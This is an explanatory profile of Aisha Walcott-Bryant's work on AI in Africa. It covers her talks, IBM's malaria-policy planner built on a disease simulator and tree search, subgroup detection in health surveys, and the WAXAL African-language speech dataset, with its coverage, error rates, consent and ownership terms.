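# Aisha Walcott-Bryant on inclusive and responsible AI deployment in Africa

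## Aisha Walcott-Bryant's work and the record of her talks

Aisha Walcott-Bryant is a computer scientist and the head of Google Research Africa, which has sites in Ghana and Kenya. She came to Google from IBM Research Africa in Nairobi, where she led teams working on transport, water and health. Her public talks are mostly about how to build AI systems that work for people in African countries, where data is often scarce and few of the big AI laboratories have offices.

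### Career

Walcott-Bryant trained in robotics and wrote her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how mobile robots navigate places where other things are also moving. She then worked in Spain, at Barcelona Digital and the telephone company Telefónica, on "smarter cities" projects that included planning trips across several kinds of transport. The source for these years is the fullest biography of her, which accompanies *AI + Africa = Global Innovation*, the abstract of her 2020 keynote.

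Transport was also her first subject at IBM. According to ICLR's *Invited talk by Aisha Walcott* (2021), her team developed ways to capture data on driving and infrastructure in developing cities, and tools to analyse it. She later worked on health and water, and by 2020 she managed the laboratory's AI Science and Engineering team, whose projects covered maternal and newborn health, family planning, access to water and planning measures against disease. One project, a "digital health wallet" to support continuity of care for patients, earned an honourable mention at a health informatics conference in 2019. When AMLD, a machine learning conference, announced her as a speaker for its 2021 African edition, her biography also listed new work on COVID-19 interventions. By then she was also still active in her first field, robotics, as a programme co-chair of the ICRA 2022 conference.

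She moved to Google between 2021 and the spring of 2023. TrustAI Workshop's *Keynote Announcement* (2023) introduces her as head of Google Research Kenya, working on food systems and food security. GeoAI Africa's *Keynote Announcement* (2024) has the same text. Both also list her as a board member of a doctoral programme in data science at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences. By July 2025 she was signing company announcements as head of Google Research Africa.

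### The company laboratories and the Deep Learning Indaba

IBM Research opened its Nairobi office, its first in Africa, in late 2013 and added one in Johannesburg in 2016. Google opened an AI laboratory in Accra in 2019. Both companies wanted these offices to do fundamental research, like their laboratories elsewhere, on problems their staff could see around them. According to MIT Technology Review's *The future of AI research is in Africa* (2019), IBM's researchers in Johannesburg found that South African cancer data took four years from diagnosis to reach the government, compared with two in the United States. Part of the delay came from experts reading free-text pathology reports one at a time and sorting each into one of 42 cancer types. The team built a prototype that labelled the reports automatically and in 2019 was still trying to make it work at scale.

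A group of researchers founded the Deep Learning Indaba, the annual pan-African machine learning meeting, in 2017 and named it after a Zulu word for a gathering. According to University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* (2019), they wanted Africans to become contributors to AI as well as its "owners" and "shapers". About 700 people came to the 2019 meeting. Deep Learning Indaba's *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026) reports 988 attendees in Kigali in 2025, and another 6,000 at the smaller IndabaX events that local organisers ran in 47 countries.

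Eleven of the Indaba's 34 sponsors were American companies, including Google and Microsoft, according to *Africa is building an AI industry that doesn't look like Silicon Valley* (Gershgorn, 2019). After the first meeting, the founders wrote that so much foreign money, and so many speakers from foreign companies, might leave the impression that "one must leave the continent to have an impactful career". Teki Akuetteh Falconer, who used to run Ghana's data protection commission, saw less of a problem. She told Gershgorn that American technology companies were among the few organisations with a matching interest in expanding internet infrastructure.

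The ties have since become closer. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2025* (2025) lists the company as a sponsor and names two of its researchers as Indaba trustees and others as executive board members. Deep Learning Indaba chose "Sovereign Intelligence" as its 2026 theme, which the organisers use to mean Africa's ability to "build, steward, and understand its own systems, its own data". Google also sponsored the 2026 meeting.

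As the head of a company laboratory, Walcott-Bryant has computing power, engineers and money that few African universities can match, and she also represents the company that supplies them. *5 ways we're bringing AI innovations to people across Africa* (Walcott-Bryant and Matias, 2025), which she wrote with the head of Google Research, presented Google's African projects on the day the company announced $37 million in cumulative funding for AI research and development on the continent. She knows first-hand how her teams choose problems and work with partners, but she is an interested party on how much good the resulting tools do, so her claims about their benefits need evidence from other sources.

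Some of Walcott-Bryant's themes are common among people in her job. Charity Wayua, who led IBM's Nairobi laboratory in 2019, told MIT Technology Review that "technology is only half of the equation" and that the other half was understanding the problem. She added that a perfect system is pointless if nobody wants to use it. Moustapha Cisse, then director of Google's Accra laboratory, said research could not be detached from its surroundings. Walcott-Bryant's emphasis on starting from the problem may well be her own conviction, but heads of such laboratories were already explaining their work this way before she ran one.

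### Training data, representativeness and local validation

Before opening its Accra laboratory, Google worked with farmers in rural Tanzania and built a model that diagnoses early disease in cassava, a staple crop. The model runs on a farmer's phone without an internet connection.

A model of this kind typically learns from training data made up of photographs of leaves that experts have labelled as healthy or diseased. If nearly all of the photographs come from one district, with its own cassava varieties and light, the model may do poorly on leaves from a district where the plants look different. Representativeness is how closely a dataset matches the people, places or languages on which a system will be used, and this dataset would not be very representative of the second district.

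A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail often in one district. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is tested on 900 photographs from the first district and 100 from the second, and gets 95% of the first group right and 60% of the second. That makes 855 plus 60 correct answers, or 91.5% overall, but a farmer in the second district still gets a wrong answer four times in ten. Gathering more photographs from the first district would raise the overall accuracy but do little for that farmer.

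Local validation catches this by testing the system on data and users from the place where it will be used, before people there rely on it. For cassava, that means photographing plants in the second district on the phones farmers own and comparing the model's answers with those of a plant pathologist in the field. The test may also reveal faults unrelated to the training data, such as a camera too poor to show the early spots or instructions in a language the farmer does not read.

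### What survives of the talks

Walcott-Bryant has spoken at machine learning meetings since at least 2019, but organisers mostly published her biography and not her argument.

| Date | Occasion | What documents it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2019 | Keynote, Deep Learning Indaba, Nairobi | Programme entry with no title or abstract |
| 2020 | Keynote, ICLR | Her own abstract (Walcott-Bryant) |
| 2021 | Invited talk, ICLR workshop on AI for public health | Biography in place of an abstract (ICLR) |
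| 2021 | AMLD Africa | Speaker page with biography (AMLD) |
| 2023 | Keynote, workshop on trustworthy AI | Announcement, title "TBD" (TrustAI Workshop) |
| 2024 | Keynote, workshop on geospatial AI | Announcement, title "TBD" (GeoAI Africa) |
| 21 August 2025 | Panel on robotics, Indaba, Kigali | Employer's list of staff activities (Google Research) |
| 22 August 2025 | Panel on responsible AI, Indaba, Kigali | Employer's list and the workshop's own page |

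The Nairobi keynote was the most prominent of her Indaba appearances. Deep Learning Indaba's *Programme* schedules her for 75 minutes on the Monday morning at Kenyatta University, straight after the welcome speeches, but lists her talk only as "Keynote I". Most of the other keynotes have titles. Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of race and technology at Princeton, spoke on "Innovation, Imagination, and Inequity", and Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard spoke on reinforcement learning for healthcare decisions. In *Deep Learning Indaba 2019*, neylicious (2019), an attendee from Tanzania, wrote warmly about Benjamin's keynote but did not mention Walcott-Bryant's. The content of her talk is unknown. She may have spoken about health, since her team was working on it at the time and her ICLR keynote the following year was about AI for global health, but this is a guess.

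The two workshop announcements are weaker evidence still, because they show only that the organisers expected her. The TrustAI organisers posted theirs on 15 June 2023, with a biography that described the May 2023 ICLR conference as upcoming. The GeoAI organisers used the same biography in June 2024, more than a year after that conference. It was plainly a stock text, so its lines about food security don't indicate what she planned to say about trust or maps. There is also some reason to doubt that she gave the 2024 keynote. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2024* (2024) names several employees as keynote speakers at other workshops. For the GeoAI workshop, it lists two of her colleagues, William Ogallo and Sekou Remy, as organisers, but no keynote by her. This isn't proof, because company lists can miss late changes.

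There is better evidence for the Kigali panels of 2025. Google named her for both, and Deep Learning Indaba (2025) confirms that the workshops were on the programme for those days. The robotics panel fits her doctorate. The other panel was part of "Responsible AI: from Africa to the World", whose organisers planned to finish with an action plan for two-way collaboration between the international AI community and grassroots African researchers. They put her on the panel with Benjamin Rosman, a co-founder of the Indaba and of the African AI company Lelapa AI. No account of her own contribution is available.

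She probably did not speak at the 2026 Indaba in Lagos. Google Research (2026) published a similar list of its staff's activities there, and it does not include her. The workshops on trustworthy and geospatial AI both continued, with other Google researchers as advisers.

The record also includes events outside machine learning. Next Einstein Forum's *Aisha Walcott-Bryant* (2020) announced her for a half-hour session at the African launch of International Mathematics Day on 13 March 2020, again giving a biography but no topic. In 2025 she gave a keynote to CGIAR, an international partnership for agricultural research.

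The longest record of her own words comes from a panel in Delhi on 20 February 2026 about "small AI", meaning cheap models that suit local conditions and can run on modest devices. Digital Watch's *How Small AI Solutions Are Creating Big Social Change* (2026) combines a summary of the session with a transcript, and the two are not equally reliable. The transcript was evidently produced by speech recognition software. It names "Macquarie University", which is in Australia, as a partner in collecting African speech, but she almost certainly said Makerere University, in Uganda. When she began to explain how her team wanted to create WAXAL, an open dataset of African-language speech, the software repeated "we wanted to create this" more than a dozen times and lost the rest of the sentence. Still, her meaning is clear in whole passages.

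The summary is easier to read than the transcript but less reliable. Its "action items" include a commitment by Google Research Africa to keep releasing open models and voice datasets, but the transcript lines cited for this contain no such promise. Walcott-Bryant described Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, in those lines and said that small versions could run on laptops and tablets. Where the two differ, the transcript is better evidence of her views, even though it garbles some names.

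Walcott-Bryant returns to several questions in these remarks. She first asks whether a problem needs AI at all. If pressing a red button would solve it, she told the Delhi panel, "just build the red button". If the problem does need AI, she asks what researchers can build without the instruments and data that Europeans and Americans take for granted, who should collect the data, and whether those people know the language and the place. She also asks what part a company like Google should play when a solution depends on government policy and on people changing what they do. Finally, she asks how the tool will reach a village with a poor internet connection, and whether the people building it have spent any time there.

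## Health planning tools and whether officials can trust them

In April 2020 Walcott-Bryant was one of eight keynote speakers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference held online that year. Her talk was titled "AI + Africa = Global Innovation". According to AIhub's *Summarising the keynotes at ICLR* (2020), the fullest written account of the talk, she argued that AI research in Africa can have global impact. The continent has more than a billion people, over 3,000 ethnic groups and over 2,000 languages, and she saw this diversity as an opportunity to study complex research questions. Her laboratory was studying how AI could improve health systems, and she gave as examples a planner for malaria control and methods for finding groups of people whose health outcomes differ from everyone else's.

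In her abstract, Walcott-Bryant also wrote that people were captivated by AI's promise "while wary of its possible misuse", and contrasted AI that supports radiologists with AI that generates realistic fake videos. Fake videos are mostly a problem of bad intentions, but a malaria-planning tool, one of her own examples, can cause harm that nobody intends if it recommends the wrong plan and an official follows it.

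### How the malaria planner works

The planner helps an official decide how much to spend over several years on insecticide-treated bed nets and on spraying insecticide indoors. It combines a disease simulator with a search method that chooses which plans to simulate.

The team used OpenMalaria, a simulator that malaria researchers had already built. It models a population of individuals who catch malaria, seek treatment, and recover or die. The user enters the share of people who will get nets and the share whose homes will be sprayed. The simulator returns the resulting illness and deaths, and the team's software turns these into costs and a single score. Who falls ill depends partly on chance, so the same plan scores a little differently each time.

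There are too many possible malaria control plans to simulate them all. If coverage of bed nets and of spraying can each be set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, each has 11 possible levels, which gives 121 combinations a year and about 26 billion plans over five years. Makondo, Folarin and colleagues (2021) report in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control* that a single simulation run for a population of 100,000 can take hours.

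The keynote's answer was Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many sequences of choices and spends more simulations on the promising ones. The first branches of the tree are the options for year one. Each of these splits into the options for year two, and so on, so that a complete path through the tree is a five-year plan. The standard method repeats four steps:

1. Starting at year one, follow the branches with the highest selection score until reaching an option that the search has not tried.
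2. Add that option to the tree.
3. Fill in the remaining years, for instance at random, and run the simulator on the whole plan.
4. Pass the result back up the path, updating the average score and the number of runs for every option on it.

AIhub calls the last step "backpropagation", which is also the name of a different procedure for training neural networks. The usual selection score in the first step is

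mean score + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of runs through that option, N is the number of runs through all the options at that point, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The first term favours options that have done well so far. The second favours options with few runs, whose averages are still unreliable.

Here is an illustration with invented scores, where higher is better, N = 100 and c = 1:

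| Plan | Mean score | Runs (n) | Exploration term | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.55 | 10 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| C | 0.40 | 30 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

The search tries B next. A has the better average, but ten runs are too few to show that B is worse. If B's average stayed at 0.55, the search would run B 34 more times before going back to A.

### The published results

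AIhub describes the keynote's case study as malaria in Uganda, but the team's first detailed paper, *Novel Exploration Techniques (NETs) for Malaria Policy Interventions* (2017), covers Rachuonyo South in western Kenya. Bent, Remy and colleagues, with Walcott-Bryant as fourth author, looked for the best single level of nets and spraying to set for a whole five-year period. They compared three search methods, none of them tree search, and gave each one 512 simulations.

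They scored each plan by its cost per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. To calculate the score, they added the cost of the nets and spraying to the change in hospital costs, then divided by the number of DALYs averted. They priced nets at $8.52 each and spraying at $0.73 per person covered.

Malaria researchers had already studied this district with the same simulator. They found the existing policy, with nets for 56% of people and spraying for 70%, to be the most cost-effective. For the greatest health benefit they recommended raising these to 80% and 90% and adding screening in schools. The three search methods instead favoured keeping nets at about the existing level and almost ending spraying. These are the two best plans from each:

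| Search method | Nets | Spraying | Cost per DALY averted | DALYs averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of the scores | 60% | 4% | $28.90 | 11,800 |
| | 58% | 33% | $30.10 | 12,300 |
| Genetic algorithm | 55% | 0% | $25.50 | 8,690 |
| | 55% | 21% | $26.80 | 11,600 |
| Neural network | 55% | 8% | $27.60 | 11,600 |
| | 55% | 28% | $30.20 | 11,000 |

The genetic algorithm's second plan costs only $1.30 more per DALY averted than its first and averts a third more DALYs, so a health minister with a slightly larger budget might well prefer it. Bent and colleagues called the work preliminary. Their planner could not change the time of year for an intervention or direct nets to households with young children, and they had studied only one place.

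The team was modest about these results at first. In *Reshaping the use of digital tools to fight malaria*, Remy, Bent and Bore (2018), who thanked Walcott-Bryant as one of their managers, wrote that they did "not assert that these results are better" than the insight behind current policy, and that they hoped to start a dialogue. On its project page *Accelerated Decision Making with AI*, IBM went further and said that the published recommendation for western Kenya should be reconsidered because it appeared to come from a local optimum, a plan that beats similar plans but isn't the best overall. The modest claim fits the evidence better, since the whole comparison took place inside one simulator.

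The next step was to let plans change from year to year. Bent's Oxford thesis, *Machine learning applied to prediction, control and planning from dynamic epidemiological models* (2020), covers both the earlier approach and methods that make a sequence of decisions. The team also turned the malaria problem into a public test environment for other researchers. It was the basis of a contest, without prizes, at the 2019 Indaba, where participants wrote programs that learned a malaria policy by trial and error. *IBM Malaria Challenge* (2019), the contest's page on the competition platform Zindi, lists 67 people who joined and 22 who were active.

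Makondo and colleagues, some of them also at IBM, later used this environment to compare a range of methods. Each method had 400 attempts at a five-year plan, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times. One method, which used the selection rule given above without a tree, earned an average reward of just over 300 when it had to make the same choice every year and about 350 when it could choose separately for each year. This supports the view in AIhub's summary that the most effective plans vary over time.

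The case for tree search itself is weaker. Makondo and colleagues did not test it, and Bayesian optimisation, a general method for problems where each trial uses a lot of resources, performed best in their study. Its average score was over 400, and none of the learning methods beat it. They thought it would probably perform less well with more interventions and longer periods. Tree search may be more useful in those cases. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control* (2021), from a separate team, introduced a version of tree search designed to learn from only a few trials.

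This later work gives some support to Walcott-Bryant's argument about global value. Her laboratory chose the problem because malaria is endemic in the surrounding area, and it became a test case for general algorithms that researchers elsewhere also worked on. This benefited AI research, but it doesn't show whether anyone in Rachuonyo South was better protected from malaria.

### Finding groups with unusual outcomes

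The keynote's second example uses survey data on contraception and on maternal and newborn health to find groups with unusual outcomes, so that officials can direct help to them. The family planning part is based on *Decision Platform for Pattern Discovery and Causal Effect Estimation in Contraceptive Discontinuation*, which Walcott-Bryant co-wrote with Cintas, Raghavendra and others. Many women stop using contraception for reasons that are poorly understood, and the paper presents a system that looks for patterns of contraceptive use found only in a particular group.

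AIhub does not name the method described in the talk, but subset scanning is an established method for this kind of task. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) defines it as a search for the group of records whose outcomes differ most from what was expected. One such group might be "women under 25, in rural areas, with no secondary schooling". The number of possible groups grows exponentially, so checking them all soon becomes impossible, but some scoring formulas have a mathematical property that allows a much faster search.

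*Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups* (2022) gives one such formula. For a group of N people, of whom k have the outcome, with an expected rate of μ, the score is the largest value that

k log q − N log(1 − μ + qμ)

can take for any q. Here q is how many times higher the odds of the outcome are in the group than expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of women are expected to stop using a contraceptive within a year, but in one group of 100 women 45 stop. The best q is 1.91 and the score is 5.0. In a group of 20 women where nine stop, the rate is the same but the score is only 1.0, because a small group is weaker evidence.

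Gaps in the surveys can hide a group completely. If interviewers never reach a remote district where many newborns die, the data won't include those deaths and no algorithm can find them. In *Prediction of neonatal mortality in Sub-Saharan African countries* (2020), Walcott-Bryant's IBM colleagues Tadesse, Cintas and others wrote that existing datasets were too small for this kind of work, partly because different surveys covered different places and years. They tried linking datasets, such as a 2016 survey from Ethiopia and a 2014 survey from Ghana, which both have information on newborn deaths.

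Sparse data can also make an ordinary group look unusual. Suppose that every newborn has a 3% risk of dying, and that a survey divides births into 100 groups of 20. By chance alone, about 12 groups will contain two or more deaths, a rate at least three times the true one. Researchers can guard against this by checking how often a search finds an equally high score when there is no real pattern. *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups* includes a test of this kind. The test does not help when people are missing from the data, or when two linked surveys asked a question differently. In the second case, the "unusual group" may just be everyone who answered one of the questionnaires.

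Old data is another problem. In *Understanding drivers of neonatal mortality in Zimbabwe*, Mbinda, Kananura and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,941 births from three national surveys, the latest from 2015. Newborn mortality in Zimbabwe has risen while other measures of child mortality have improved, so an official in 2026 would want to know whether the same groups are at risk as a decade ago.

Identifying a real and current group doesn't explain why it differs from others. If women on one contraceptive stop more often, the cause could be side effects, supply problems or the kind of clinic that offers it. A randomised trial could separate these causes but costs a lot. *Using Causal Inference to Investigate Contraceptive Discontinuation in Sub-Saharan Africa*, by Akinwande, MacGregor and colleagues, instead used surveys to estimate how injectable contraceptives affect the chance that a woman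 stops within 12 months. This is cheaper, but such estimates are generally reliable only if the survey measured the other relevant differences between the women.

### What an official can check

According to AIhub, Walcott-Bryant stressed that the malaria model must be explainable. This is reasonable, since an official has to defend a plan to colleagues and donors. But explaining why the search selected a plan does not show that the simulator is accurate.

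The search is the easier part to explain, because the software can show how many times it tried each option, how well each did, and how close the runner-up came. An official can also check the assumptions in the score, and object to them, without understanding tree search. Some of these assumptions matter a lot. Bent and colleagues set life expectancy at 46.6 years and counted the years that each person lost before that age, so the death of a 50-year-old added nothing to the total. Their formula for discounting future years, as printed, also gives a newborn's death slightly less weight than a 14-year-old's.

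To check the simulator against local data, the official could ask the team to simulate the past few years in the district, with the nets and spraying that people there received, and compare the results with the clinics' records. The planner needs this local validation again in each new district.

Suppose the mosquitoes in one district have become resistant to the insecticide, but the simulator doesn't include this. Every run then overstates what spraying can do. More runs make the average more precise without correcting the error, so a bad plan looks more certain. Searching for the highest-scoring plans may make this worse, since some score highly only because the simulator is wrong about them.

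Something like this may have happened in IBM's test environment. Makondo and colleagues describe an earlier team that beat two other methods by adapting its algorithm to exploit a break in the sequence of years. They noted that the break might be an artefact of that version of the malaria model. A program that wins by exploiting a quirk of the software may produce a plan that is no use in a real district.

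AIhub reports that Walcott-Bryant also claimed the approach could be replicated and scaled to other diseases, including COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS. This is plausible for the search method, which needs only a simulator that takes a plan and returns a score. Makondo and colleagues cite similar work by other researchers on COVID-19 and pandemic influenza. But the simulator, the list of possible actions, the costs and the local checks would all have to be new, and these are most of the work. *A Platform for Disease Intervention Planning* (Wachira, Remy and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general system from her team, but the system's preliminary tests were about malaria. Her biography for AMLD does not connect her COVID-19 work with the malaria planner.

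There is no public evidence that a health ministry ever used the planner to choose a policy. *Africa's AI Innovations for Global Health*, a 22-minute talk by Walcott-Bryant (2020), is listed as covering the impact of IBM's work on "curbing the disease", but the listing gives no figures and names no government. Part of the difficulty was that malaria models were hard to set up, run and interpret, as Remy and colleagues wrote in 2018.

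After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, IBM also worked with the health management team of Port Loko district in Sierra Leone and the aid organisation GOAL Global on a tool for tracking disease. *Design and evaluation of a web-based decision support tool* (2018) describes the health team as a partner in the design. The tool was less ambitious than the malaria planner, but it had intended users from the beginning.

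Newer malaria projects often forecast cases and leave the choice of intervention to people. Researchers at the Ifakara Health Institute in Tanzania used machine learning to predict malaria in several districts, and used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. They found the previous month's weather was essential for accurate predictions. A health officer can compare that finding with what is known about rain and mosquitoes, and the forecast with clinic records a few weeks later. A five-year plan is much harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other plans.

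Developers in 2026 are also paying more attention to whether health workers will use these systems. EMJ's *AI Predicts Malaria Risk in Real Time* reports that the success of a malaria platform published that year depends on frontline staff finding it usable and on making AI part of routine public health decisions. The platform's developers also want to check, after an intervention ends, whether it changed the number of cases. In a brief on building malaria early warning into national government systems, the American research organisation AIR (2026) similarly argues that researchers must go beyond technical precision if they want early warning systems to last. The brief also describes a shared data platform that prepares old and new datasets for a wide range of users.

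## African-language speech data and who benefits from it

Google released WAXAL, its open dataset of African-language speech, in February 2026. In a statement for the launch, quoted in *Google launches WAXAL AI speech project in 21 African languages* (Ozibo, 2026), Walcott-Bryant said the dataset would let students, researchers and entrepreneurs "build technology on their own terms, in their own languages", and so reach over 100 million people. That figure is the number of people who speak the languages, not an estimate of how many will use the results. She also co-wrote the 47-author paper about the dataset, *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026).

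People's ability to build technology in their own languages depends on how much usable speech the dataset has for each one. Who controls the data and what else a developer needs affect whether people can decide for themselves how to build it.

Most African languages are low-resource, meaning there is little recorded or written data for building AI systems, however many people speak them. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports that only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many AI developers start from, are in an African language, and that the archive recognises just 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. Speech recognition also needs recordings with matching transcripts, and for most of these languages somebody has to make them from scratch.

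### How the partners made the recordings

A speech recognition system, which turns speech into text, has to handle many different voices speaking naturally. The partners therefore showed participants pictures on more than 50 topics and asked them to describe each one aloud in their own language. In the blog post *WAXAL*, Google managers Siyavora and Diack (2026) write that this produced more natural speech than traditional methods, including switches between languages. Local experts then transcribed some of the recordings, with manual checks for quality.

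Some of the pictures came from Open Images, a public collection. Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) describe it as centred on the United States and Europe in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*. This could leave gaps in the vocabulary, since speakers describe only what they see. But at least some prompts were local. One Amharic speaker described a small cosmetics shop and guessed that it was in Addis Ababa or another Ethiopian town.

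Building a synthetic voice requires recordings of a few people reading clearly in a quiet room. Community members worked in pairs to write scripts of 10,000 to 20,000 words and took turns reading and recording. Some used project money to build their own studio boxes. The current version of the dataset has 103 studio speakers, with four to eight per language.

African universities and companies led the data collection, with guidance from Google. The division of work below comes from the current paper and *WaxalNLP*, the Hugging Face page where people download the data.

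| Partner | Natural speech | Studio recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Makerere University, Uganda | Acholi, Luganda, Masaaba, Runyankole, Soga | Acholi, Runyankole; Luganda and Swahili with Loud and Clear |
| University of Ghana | Akan, Dagaare, Dagbani, Ewe, Ikposo | Akan (Fante and Twi), Baoulé, Ewe |
| Digital Umuganda, Rwanda, with Addis Ababa University | Amharic, Fula, Lingala, Malagasy, Oromo, Shona, Sidama, Tigrinya, Wolaytta | None |
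| Media Trust | None | Fula, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba |
| Loud and Clear | None | Kikuyu, Luo; Luganda and Swahili with Makerere |

Siyavora and Diack also credit the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Senegal with studio recordings, but according to Google's launch post, *Introducing WAXAL*, the institute was working on data for future releases. The launch post is probably right, because the current breakdown of studio speech lists nothing from the institute.

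### How much speech there is

The published totals differ a lot, mainly because the dataset kept changing.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Languages | Transcribed hours | Studio hours | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | 21 | 1,250 | over 20 | over 11,000 |
| February | Hugging Face | 27 codes | 1,250 | over 180 | not given |
| 6 March | Siyavora and Diack | 27 | 1,846 | over 565 | not given |
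| 17 November | Diack and colleagues | 27 | 2,340 | 247 | over 14,100 |

About 11% of the recorded speech had a transcript at launch, and about 17% has one now. The untranscribed recordings are still useful for some kinds of training, but a developer can't use them directly to teach a system which words match which sounds.

Most of the growth in transcribed speech seems to come from Ethiopia. The launch post lists no Ethiopian languages. In the current version, Amharic, Oromo, Sidama, Tigrinya and Wolaytta have 1,095 transcribed hours between them. The other 14 languages with transcripts have 1,245, almost exactly the launch total.

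The number of languages also depends on how one counts Akan. Hugging Face lists 27 codes, including one for Akan and one each for its varieties Fante and Twi. The current paper also lists 27 languages, but it counts Akan once and adds Baoulé and Nigerian Pidgin. A figure of 24 has circulated too. Dividing 1,250 hours by 24 gives an average of 52 hours per language, which is too low because several languages have only studio recordings. Hugging Face lists the 1,250 hours as covering 19 languages, an average of 66 hours each. If the 1,250 hours did not yet include the Ethiopian languages, the average was 89.

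The November figure of 247 hours is the best one for studio speech. It is less than half the March figure, but it comes with a breakdown by language that adds up to the total.

The amount of transcribed speech varies widely by language. Sidama has 223 hours and Acholi has 32. Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Swahili, among the most widely spoken languages in Africa, have studio recordings but no transcribed natural speech. A developer in northern Nigeria could use WAXAL to build a synthetic Hausa voice, but not to train a system that recognizes what Hausa callers say. Only six languages have both kinds of data, and one of them, Fula, has less than two hours of studio speech.

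WAXAL takes its name from Wolof, but the dataset doesn't include the language. A separate project in Senegal has since collected and annotated more than 210 hours of Wolof, Pulaar and Serer speech, according to allAfrica's *Plus de 210 heures de données vocales collectées en trois langues nationales* (2026). The project's partners include Senegal's digital ministry and the French embassy.

### How well the trained systems work

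Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If someone says "the clinic opens at nine tomorrow" and the system writes "the clinic open nine tomorrow morning", it has replaced "opens" with "open", dropped "at" and added "morning". That is three errors in six spoken words, an error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words that nobody said.

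Word error rate penalizes mistakes heavily in languages such as Luganda, where one long word can carry a subject, a tense and an object. A single wrong sound makes the whole word count as an error. One of the models that Diack and colleagues trained got 19% of Luganda words wrong but only 4% of the characters, so a reader could probably follow much of its output.

The best independent test is *WaxalNet* (2026), by Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, most of whom are at Carnegie Mellon University's Africa campus. They trained existing speech models further on WAXAL and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. Here are some of their results for Omnilingual, a family of models from Meta. The model without the WAXAL training is the largest in the family, and the models with it are much smaller.

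| Language | Transcribed hours in WAXAL | Error rate without WAXAL training | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 46 | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Sidama | 223 | 72.7% | 28.2% |
| Lingala | 102 | 35.3% | 30.1% |
| Acholi | 32 | 60.7% | 33.1% |
| Wolaytta | 217 | 85.2% | 36.6% |
| Ikposo | 104 | 84.3% | 69.2% |
| Average of all 19 | 123 | 52.3% | 31.5% |

The gains are large for most languages, but an average error rate of 31.5% still means about three errors in every ten words. More data does not guarantee a better system. Ikposo has more than twice as many hours of data as Luganda but six times the error rate. Its vowels are part of the problem. When the researchers stopped distinguishing some similar vowels, the error rate fell by 10 to 13 points but stayed near 60%. For Lingala, WAXAL did not improve on the best existing system, another Meta model that had an error rate of 29.5% without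 it.

A further experiment gives the best support for Walcott-Bryant's emphasis on people's own languages. Olufemi and colleagues trained a model on 18 of the languages and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for seven languages. Each time, the model did 6 to 47 points worse on the missing language than it had before the training. Giving a larger model ten transcribed examples of the language helped, but its error rate was still 19 points higher on average than that of a model trained on the language itself. The result suggests that a country can't rely on its neighbour's data, though it may not hold for every kind of transfer, because the models' original training had included all of these languages.

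Diack and colleagues also found that training on WAXAL cut average error rates from 98% to 43% for a small Gemma model and from 123% to 51% for OpenAI's Whisper. After training on Malagasy, though, Whisper got stuck repeating fragments such as "ny ny ny" in 87% of its transcripts, and only 14 of 2,290 were good. Two other models transcribed Malagasy much better.

They then used Gemini, another Google model, to judge whether the Gemma transcripts kept the speaker's meaning. Its scores averaged 0.74 out of 1. Native speakers gave broadly similar scores (a correlation of 0.71), but they checked only 99 transcripts, all in Akan or Amharic, so this is weak evidence that Gemini's scores are reliable for the other 17 languages.

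The tests are also weak evidence of how a system would perform in a clinic or a bank. People describing pictures are often somewhere quieter than people describing symptoms, and they use different words. Olufemi and colleagues warn that error rates are still too high for healthcare without further validation, while Ozibo lists automated health information among the possible benefits. A developer who wanted to offer that service would first need to validate the system locally, with patients' own accents, phones and questions.

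### Dialect, speakers and consent

Diack and colleagues admit that the recordings may not cover the full range of dialects, despite efforts to recruit varied speakers. The number of speakers ranges from 165 for Masaaba to 441 for Oromo. This is reasonable for training, but Olufemi and colleagues note that several languages have few speakers in the test set, so a few people can affect the score.

The first release also allowed recordings of the same person to appear in both the training and test data for 13 languages, which makes a system look better than it is. When the team separated the speakers, error rates rose by two to three percentage points, but most of the improvement remained.

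All the participants and voice actors consented to an open release, and the team removed personal details. Diack and colleagues acknowledge that accent and language can still hint at a person's background. The risk is probably greatest for the studio speakers, because there are few of them. In tests on three languages, synthetic voices trained on their recordings scored 0.83 to 0.85 for similarity to the real speaker. A standard threshold for deciding that two clips are of the same person is 0.65. Olufemi and colleagues forbid voice cloning without consent in the guidelines for their own models, but the dataset's licence has no such rule.

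The team answers that the benefit to the community outweighs unforeseen risks. That may be true overall, but 103 people bear the risk for a benefit shared by millions.

### Who owns the data

Ozibo reports that the partner institutions "retain full ownership of the data". Google's launch post omits the word "full", and Siyavora and Diack tie ownership to a "shared commitment" to make everything openly available. According to the Hugging Face page, Google and the Gates Foundation paid for the collection under an agreement to open the dataset to everyone. Owners can normally refuse access or charge for it, but the partners had agreed before the release to do neither.

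The current licence is CC-BY, which lets anyone copy the data, change it and use it commercially as long as they give credit. Google, its competitors or a student in Kampala can therefore build products with it without owing the partners any payment under the licence. As owners, the partners can still offer the data elsewhere on other terms, unless their contracts prevent it, but they can't take the licence back from people who follow it. The speakers have even less control, since the claim of ownership covers the institutions that recorded them.

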